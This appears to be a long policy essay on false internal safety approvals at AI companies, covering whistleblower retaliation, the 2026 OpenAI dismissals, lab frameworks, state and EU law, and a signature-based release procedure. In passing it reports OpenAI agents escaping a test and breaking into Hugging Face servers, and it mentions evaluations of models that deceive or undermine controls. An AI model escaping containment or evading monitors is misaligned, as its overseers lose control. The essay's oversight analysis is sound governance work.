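People who contradict senior management in public often face retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their duties change significantly. The figure probably overstates the danger of an ordinary objection, because the sample leaves out people who raised a problem quietly and got it fixed. Still, an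 employee deciding whether to speak up will have heard only of the public cases.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

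On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that barred criticism of the company over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the risks that concerned them were legal. Misstating an internal approval may also be legal.

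The same day, The New York Times published Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which had skipped a review. Kokotajlo, who had refused to promise to stay silent, knew about the test from others at OpenAI. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety record, noted that Microsoft corrected its denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

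In summer 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). In a letter to Altman, Republican senator Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees" from talking to regulators. Senator Schatz's office published a letter asking whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it required of its suppliers.

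### What staff have said since

No AI company appears to have published a survey asking its staff whether they would challenge a doubtful approval. The nearest substitutes are petitions and interviews with reporters. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

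This is far more open dissent than in 2024, when none of OpenAI's current employees signed the right to warn letter by name. But a petition lets people speak together about the whole industry, and by September some executives were calling for a slowdown too. An employee has less company when telling an executive that a specific statement about one model is false. A reporter's sources are also self-selected, so their accounts can't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

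The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes the best-documented warning from that year. Two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

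The two employees said OpenAI made no extra safety checks after the emails, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. In the same summary, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. At the end of October, OpenAI said that its new monitoring software had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. That supports the employees' complaint, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack one has already studied.

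These two employees did what the research on silence encourages when they identified a real weakness and reported it to the people in charge, in writing and in good time. The response failed. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that psychological safety mainly reduces silence, while people are more likely to volunteer concerns if they believe doing so will have an effect. An unanswered warning may therefore discourage even colleagues who are not afraid to speak up.

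Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports another complaint, from twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives. They had asked OpenAI about its security earlier in the year, and they said its August 31 reply left out the employees' warnings. If so, the lawmakers received the company's account without its employees' objections, much as NASA's top officials were not told of engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

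### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. None of the three is known to have accused anyone of misstating an approval, but their firing may affect whether others at the company will talk to reviewers and auditors.

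On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, saying they had acted within the company's working norms and were not the source of a September leak about the Astra model. Regarding the investigation, Korbak and colleagues wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they existed at the time.

Each of them also described being told something different about the reason:

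- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets. He denied doing so, and the letter adds that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.
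- Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had needed it for recruiting, asked the IT staff to remove it afterward, and they did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Forlini notes that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. METR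 declined to comment.

According to Constantin, later reports said OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in with METR. Each side can use this detail, since someone leaking secrets might turn on disappearing messages, but so might a careful person discussing a security incident. The messages that could have settled the question are presumably gone.

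The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and his colleagues say the company was still writing them. Dated copies of the policies would do much to resolve this, but neither side has published any. OpenAI may be holding back its evidence to protect the privacy of the people involved or the information it says they mishandled. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and some of the three accounts could be true even if others are false.

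The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. If engineers merely suspect that Korbak lost his job for being frank with METR, they may give the next auditor shorter answers, even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire him. The letter says people still at OpenAI have become afraid to speak, and Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". These claims come from three people who had just lost their jobs, and no survey has tested them.

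The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The letter's most practical request was for OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organizations. In its memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The House Democrats went further and asked Altman to promise not to fire anyone for sharing safety information. Any company would find it hard to make such a broad promise, because safety information can include descriptions of a model's weaknesses that would guide attackers. A written list of what staff may tell an approved auditor would be easier to keep to and would have helped both sides in this dispute.

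### Can a good culture replace hard controls?

A good culture can't replace hard controls, which are rules that work even if nobody is brave enough to speak up, such as a requirement that engineers see the reviewers' own record before they release a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader falsely claims an approval, and half of the time someone who hears the claim knows or discovers the truth. That person speaks up 40% of the time, and management then stops the launch 70% of the time. Speaking up would stop 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14%, of these launches. If a better culture doubled the rate of speaking up to 80%, the share stopped would rise to 28%. Even if everyone who knew the truth spoke up, it would be only 35%, because half of the time nobody knows, and management doesn't always stop the launch when told.

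A rule that makes engineers look at the record removes that last limit. Someone then always knows, so the company stops 28% of the launches with the poor culture and 56% with the good one. The same improvement in candor raises the share of launches stopped by 14 percentage points without the rule and by 28 with it, so each measure helps more when the company already has the other.

How much culture matters also depends on the kind of false sign-off. The surveys of teams apply directly to checks that were signed off but never performed. A tester who hasn't finished her reading must be able to tell her manager, because if the manager reacts badly, she will tick the box next time without finishing. Culture also affects whether objections are recorded, since a form can't capture one that the reviewer was afraid to raise. When a chief executive invents an approval, the research gives much less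 reason to think culture will help, and the company should rely mainly on the record.

Controls can also make speaking up easier. If everyone has to ask to see the approval every time, asking does not insult the leader, and a colleague without Murati's rank can do it. The rule also has to cover how warnings are answered. The two OpenAI employees sent their warning to the right people, but those people could reply that the schedule came first and carry on with the tests. That would have been harder if a named person outside the release team had been required to accept or reject the warning in writing before the tests went on.

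## What lab policies and laws now require of a sign-off

AI companies wrote their first frontier safety frameworks as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the framework's wording about who reviews a model and who may skip the review now has legal consequences.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

The *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly. GPT-4 Turbo, as a variant of an existing model, might well have been an unclear case. Such cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, so an employee who heard today that the legal department had exempted a model could tell that the claim named the wrong department.

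People could confuse OpenAI's two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet definitions in Californian and European law, and OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to it. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on those definitions. A lawyer could truthfully say that a model falls outside "the framework", meaning the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and a product manager could in good faith repeat this as an exemption from safety review.

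The advisory group has little independence from the people it advises. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The chief executive can also decide without the group, and so has no formal need to invent its approval, though a director or a worried engineer would probably react differently to "the group approved this" than to "I didn't ask the group". A head of product can't decide without the group unless the chief executive has delegated that power.

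OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who doubts an approval can check it this way without challenging anyone in a meeting. But she has to think to ask, and the summary may leave out a member's dissent.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the chief executive's decisions. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI made further commitments in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. The committee stayed under the nonprofit foundation and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk limits.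 Its chair, Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the for-profit company's board but may not sit on it.

The committee can stop a release only if it learns that something is wrong, and it relies on the company's leaders to brief it on the evaluations. Toner and McCauley relied on Altman's briefings in much the same way. In the 2024 update, the company also promised the committee regular contact with safety staff, so its members at least have someone else to ask.

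In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing a new version in August and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and still cited the 2025 policy. This was hardly a breach, since OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but it meant that the company first applied its highest rating under a policy it was already rewriting.

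### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive, approves decisions to develop or release particular models, and settles questions about what the policy means. Most claims about approvals and exemptions are therefore easy to check with one named employee, but a great deal also depends on that employee.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the two approvers' decision afterward, but they must approve a report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

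Anthropic has a better safeguard against withheld objections than OpenAI does. Colleagues' comments accompany each report, so directors and trustees don't rely on an executive to tell them who disagreed. At least 200 employees can read the final text in full, and all staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Any of them could notice that a concern they had raised was missing. These rules apply to the periodic reports, but the policy describes no similar distribution for the officer's approval of a single release.

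Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not work for the officer. The board hears about such reports every quarter, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who would be the subject of any complaint like Murati's.

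About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The outside reviewer does not judge whether the decisions were good. That would be a serious limitation if the aim were to find dangerous models, but it matters less for false sign-offs, where the main question is whether the lab's reviewers made the decision at all. Anthropic chooses and presumably pays the outside reviewer, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the old system.

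| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with criticism from colleagues |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What can the board do? | Reverse a decision; its committee can halt a release | Must approve in one special case, otherwise learns afterward |
| Who settles whether the policy applies? | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer |
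| What do staff see? | A summary, on request | The Risk Report, in full for at least 200 people |
| Where do staff report a breach? | A general channel for raising concerns | The officer or another executive, anonymously if they wish |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind bases its review on a *safety case*, a written argument that a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Under the framework it published in September 2025, staff prepare one when a model reaches a listed level of dangerous ability, and a governance body must find it adequate before public release. The company extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google has named several councils that may make these decisions, so a colleague told that "the council" approved a model may need to ask which one.

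Meta's February 2025 framework was less specific about who was responsible. Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed, assessed the risk remaining after safeguards. A "leadership team" then approved the release, asked for more testing or required more protection. In August 2025, xAI said it intended to assign an owner to each risk, which would at least give employees a specific person to ask.

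### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published policies of twelve companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each score with quotations. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

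The governance scores, which cover decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, are the most relevant to sign-offs. The median was 20%, but a company that adopted every best practice in the group would have scored 75%. No other part of the frameworks had such a wide gap. Most companies could improve here quickly, because naming a decision-maker or setting up an audit doesn't require solving a research problem.

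Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median score was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In a bank, internal auditors would compare a list of transactions with a list of approvals, and most of these AI companies had not committed to having anyone do the equivalent.

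The grading has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. SaferAI did the grading using a benchmark drawn from its own earlier work, and a company would lose points for having different ideas about risk management. The scores also predate Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's legal framework.

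Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic has since changed what its sign-off means. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy promised a pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. The February 2026 version dropped that approach, partly because a careful company that pauses alone may leave careless ones to lead development. Approval now records two executives' judgment that a model's benefits justify its risks. Colleagues can verify that the two made this judgment, but they can't check it against a fixed list of protections as easily as before.

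### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside researchers work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusions.

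In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. Readers therefore know more about what they can't check than they would from an ordinary system card.

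METR, an outsider, also compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic document and found the private one less definite. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But the private report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

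The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic's best guess was on the same side. But it left out the doubt, which makes it more like a withheld objection than an invented approval. The doubt also mattered under Anthropic's own policy, which sets a threshold that the company crosses if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause. If a Risk Report on a model past that threshold is heavily redacted, it must go to an outside reviewer approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR had already been reviewing the reports voluntarily, so the public wording did not prevent outside review in this case.

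OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Later that month, the company published principles for such work, including that it should have time to fix a problem before the assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols have sections on settling disputes and on discussions with employees, a subject that had figured in the dismissals a few weeks earlier.

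Two of the four have described their assignments. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its access an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

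Apollo Research had reason to use that right within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that the team could not reach a definite answer. Other safety researchers had already told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but thinks it may satisfy the White House accord, under which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He also credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to.

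None of these assignments at OpenAI covers approvals. Apollo Research and Transluce will examine models and tests, and neither has announced a plan to check whether the Safety Advisory Group approved a given release. At Anthropic, METR's staff could presumably read the same Risk Reports as employees and question the Responsible Scaling Officer, but METR's published work so far concerns how capable and risky the models are. An evaluator could therefore show that a company's tests were excellent while an executive misreported the reviewers' conclusions to colleagues.

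### California's law and the false internal claim

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they review risks before deciding to release a model. They also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

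Nothing in that ban limits it to public statements. But it applies to the company, and apparently no court has decided whether one executive's remark to another counts as a statement by the company. The answer probably depends on what happens after the remark. If the GPT-4 Turbo episode, as Murati described it, took place today, the attorney general would have a weak case, because a colleague checked the claim and the company followed its procedure as a result.

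If nobody checked and the company released the model without review, it might have broken its own framework, which is a violation whether or not anyone lied. But that is true only if the framework required the review. At OpenAI, the chief executive may decide without the advisory group, so a lawyer could argue that a release without the group's approval broke no rule. Violations are therefore harder to establish when a company's commitments are loose. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

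The clearest breach would be for the company to repeat the false claim in the report it must publish with a new frontier model, but by then the model would already be released.

Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top group, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. In the inspection game, the law therefore adds little to the penalty for a false claim. It may be more useful in giving company lawyers a reason to ask for the reviewers' record before they let the company publish anything about a model.

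### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases the danger. Releasing a model without its safety review does not count as an incident, so California would learn of it through these reports only if the model then caused one.

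An employee might report it sooner. The law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell a superior, the attorney general or a federal authority if they have good reason to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter. The company may exclude an officer from the briefing on a report that accuses them.

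A safety tester who learned that the chief executive had invented an approval would probably qualify. The release engineer who received the false message might not, since managing catastrophic risk isn't her job. California's general labor law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, so she would have some protection if an unreviewed release broke the act. But if a colleague corrected the claim in time, there may be no violation to report. The "right to warn" letter objected to this kind of gap.

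### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The state can sue over false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees will rely on New York's general labor law. The act seems no more likely than SB 53 to cover a false claim that stays inside the company.

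Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit is the only one of these legal tools that could routinely expose a false approval nobody had reported. An auditor can learn what the procedure is by reading the framework and interviewing the compliance staff, but to find an invented approval, they would need a list of releases and the reviewers' own record of each decision.

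The EU's AI Act places duties on companies with the most capable general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report justifying each model's release. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the regulator misleading information. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is more than ten times California's.

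A false claim made inside the company becomes a problem under European law when staff copy it into a model report, which misleads the regulator, or when it leads the company to skip an assessment that the act requires. The code does more than the American laws to prevent such claims. Signatories are supposed to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the risk procedures work. One sign of a healthy risk culture, according to the code, is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

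Older law may cover some cases that these statutes miss. An executive who knowingly misleads the board can breach the duties officers owe their company, even if the public never hears about it. Directors or shareholders would normally have to bring that case, and they would first have to discover the lie.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation that a company broke its own framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards at that level to prevent the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If both claims are true, OpenAI also violated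 California law.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it took those safeguards to be necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said it had not found that ability in the model and would clarify the text. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it complied with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. Critics answered that the text was clear and that the company should have changed it before the release. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

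On OpenAI's interpretation, a safeguard for a tracked risk depended on long-range autonomy, an ability for which the company had set no formal threshold. The same 2025 policy had moved long-range autonomy out of the group of risks that OpenAI formally tracks, because the company did not yet understand well enough how that ability could cause harm. Outsiders therefore had little to check the exemption against. This doesn't prove the interpretation was wrong, since policies often contain gaps their drafters didn't notice.

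OpenAI published its interpretation with the release, so the Midas Project could challenge the grounds for the exemption. Nobody accused the company of attributing the decision to someone who had not made it, and an employee who repeated the exemption would have been reporting the company's position accurately. A false exemption would have been much harder for a watchdog to find, because there would have been no published reasoning to dispute.

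### Rules on paper

The people who carry out a company's framework can change while the framework stays the same. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had the previous month disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The published policies could not settle the disagreement because they assign duties to the Safety Advisory Group without showing who does the underlying work or how many people do it.

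Good rules can also fail without anyone breaking them on purpose. Anthropic had the most detailed governance of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, but for most of the same year its bioweapon filters were off on the platforms its contractors used. The company found and disclosed the failure itself, and an outsider could not have suspected it from reading the policy.

Testing whether a company follows its procedure requires comparing each release with what the reviewers decided about it. Anthropic's yearly procedural review and the Illinois audits could include this comparison. None of the five companies appears to publish the dates and decisions that anyone else would need to make it.

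## A release procedure that is hard to fake or bypass

An AI company could make false sign-offs much harder to get away with by combining seven rules. Each has precedents in software security, auditing or spaceflight, but no AI company appears to use all seven, so most of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

| Rule | What it mainly stops |
|---|---|
| 1. Every release needs a review unless the review body signs an exemption | False exemptions |
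| 2. Reviewers enter their own decision in a record that directors and safety staff can read | Invented approvals |
| 3. The approval names the exact model, safeguards, users and expiry date | Invented approvals that stretch a real one |
| 4. The release system won't run a model without a valid approval | Launches based on an invented approval or a false exemption, or on no claim at all |
| 5. Objectors write their own objections, which stay attached to the approval | Withheld objections |
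| 6. Someone who reports to the board back-checks a random sample | Unperformed checks |
| 7. Emergency overrides alert the board at once | Skipped reviews that the directors never hear about |

### Decisions in the reviewers' own hands

Under the first rule, a model with no decision on file counts as unreviewed. A manager who thinks an update is too small to need a review has to ask the review body, which either reviews it or signs an exemption and gives its reasons. Lawyers can advise the reviewers but can't grant an exemption. An employee who is told "Legal says we don't need a review" therefore knows that the update still needs a review or a signed exemption, even if the lawyers did say that.

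Considering every spelling correction would overwhelm reviewers, so they can also exempt whole classes of change, such as updates that leave the model's weights and safeguards untouched. Nobody has tested this rule in a trial, and the case for it comes from a few episodes, such as Mira Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo and NASA's decisions not to class O-ring and foam damage as anomalies.

Under the second rule, directors don't have to rely on a leader to tell them what was approved. A leader can still claim an approval that doesn't exist, but a director can check the claim in a minute, without asking for documents or alerting the leader. The inspection game predicts that easier checks permanently lower the rate of false claims, although the laboratory evidence is mixed. If reviewers enter their own votes, a company also avoids disputes like the one over Holden Karnofsky's vote at OpenAI.

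The record has to resist later editing. Git, the most widely used system for storing versions of code, has this property. Each version's identifier depends on all the versions before it, so anyone who rewrites an old version changes every later identifier, and colleagues who kept a copy can see that the history has changed.

A company can let its safety staff see who approved a model, for whom and on what conditions, and still restrict the test details to a few people, because some information does less damage than other information if it leaks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information that auditors need by this risk. Policies, organization charts and board minutes carry little security risk, while model weights and technical logs carry the most.

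### What an approval covers

Suppose a panel clears a chatbot for two hundred testers. Its approval might contain:

- the hash of the model's weights
- the hash of the settings file that switches on the filters and the monitoring software
- a list of the two hundred accounts
- an expiry date three months away
- the names, votes and signatures of the panel's members

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The hash therefore identifies one version of the model much more reliably than a product name, which a company may keep through many updates.

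But nobody can recognize a hash by eye, so a reviewer could sign for the wrong model without noticing. The testing software should record the hash of the version it tested and copy it into the approval automatically. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors afterward confirm that the company deployed the version that passed the safety evaluations.

Approvals expire because one that was right when the panel gave it can become wrong if reviewers learn about a new attack or testers find abilities they had missed. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, give an example of how a company could keep a safety case accurate after release. It would name two people to monitor the safety case, review the threats every quarter and hold a check-in after each release. When an approval expires, somebody has to do that work or openly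 decline to.

Any change to the listed items voids the approval. Because engineers adjust filters all the time, the panel can approve the safeguards as a minimum, so that engineers may block more requests without asking but need a new approval to block fewer. A company can't cut off millions of customers the moment an approval expires, so for a model already in use, expiry could instead stop the company from adding users and start a fixed grace period for a new review.

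This rule could catch an honest mistake like Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters. If every platform, including the contractors' platforms, had needed an approval listing its users and settings, someone would have had to request one, and a platform without the filters would not have matched an approval that required them. This is plausible, but the approval could also have listed the wrong settings.

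### A release system that refuses

Under the first three rules alone, an engineer who believed a false claim of approval could still launch the model. The fourth rule prevents this by having software check for the reviewers' digital signatures before the model can run.

A reviewer signs an approval digitally with a private key, which is a secret number stored on a small device. The device uses the key and the text of the approval to compute the signature. Any computer can then use the matching public key, which everyone can see, to confirm that this private key signed exactly this text. If someone changes "two hundred testers" to "all customers" after the reviewer signs, the confirmation fails.

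When an engineer tries to launch a model, the release system would go through these steps:

1. Compute the hash of the model's files and find an approval that lists it.
2. Confirm that enough current reviewers signed the approval.
3. Compare the safeguards, users and date with those in the approval.
4. Start the model only if everything matches.

Even if the head of product announces at the launch meeting that the panel has cleared the chatbot for the general public, and everyone present believes it, the software will still serve only the two hundred testers.

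Software developers already use a similar lock, *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), to protect programs on their way to users. The project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps in making the program and names who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of what went in and what came out. Before installing the program, the user's computer checks the records against the layout and confirms that nobody altered anything between steps. An AI company's layout could require signed records from the testers, from the engineers who built the safeguards, and from any three of the panel's five members.

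Torres-Arias and colleagues examined 30 real software supply chain attacks from 2010 to 2019 and judged whether three existing in-toto installations would have stopped them. The weakest would have stopped 25 (83%), the next 27 (90%) and the strongest all 30. All three would have stopped the 23 attacks that involved no stolen signing key. The differences came from the other seven, where requiring several signatures for the same step helped a great deal because one stolen key was then not enough.

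This is good evidence that signatures stop outsiders from tampering with software, though it is the designers' own judgment of attacks they already knew about. It is weaker evidence that signatures stop executives, who don't need to steal a reviewer's key if they can persuade the reviewer to sign. The designers also warn of a "fake-check", in which someone with a valid key signs for a step that never took place. The tester who read sixty answers and ticked the box for five hundred could do this with her own key, and the release system would accept her signature.

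Software companies also require a second person to approve changes to important code. Version 1.2 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025), a set of security standards, added rules for writing and reviewing code. At the highest level of its Source track, two trusted people must agree to every change. They must approve the final version, including any edits made during the review, and their approval in one context doesn't carry over to another. The software must clearly show reviewers what they would be accepting.

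A two-person rule that counts the author of a change as one of the two is too weak for a safety sign-off, because a head of product who proposed a launch would need only one reviewer to agree. At least two signatures should therefore come from people outside the team that wants to release the model.

### Objections in the objector's own words

Each panel member signs either a statement that they have no objection or an objection they wrote themselves, so a blank can't pass for agreement. The objections stay attached to the approval, so the chief executive sees them even if the chair writes only "Panel approves". The person who makes the final decision has to answer them in writing before the release system will accept the approval. The answer can be one sentence, and an objection doesn't block the release once answered.

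The evidence for this rule comes from accident investigations and is suggestive at best. NASA's written dissent process, for example, seems to have worked better in 2006 than in the dispute over Starliner.

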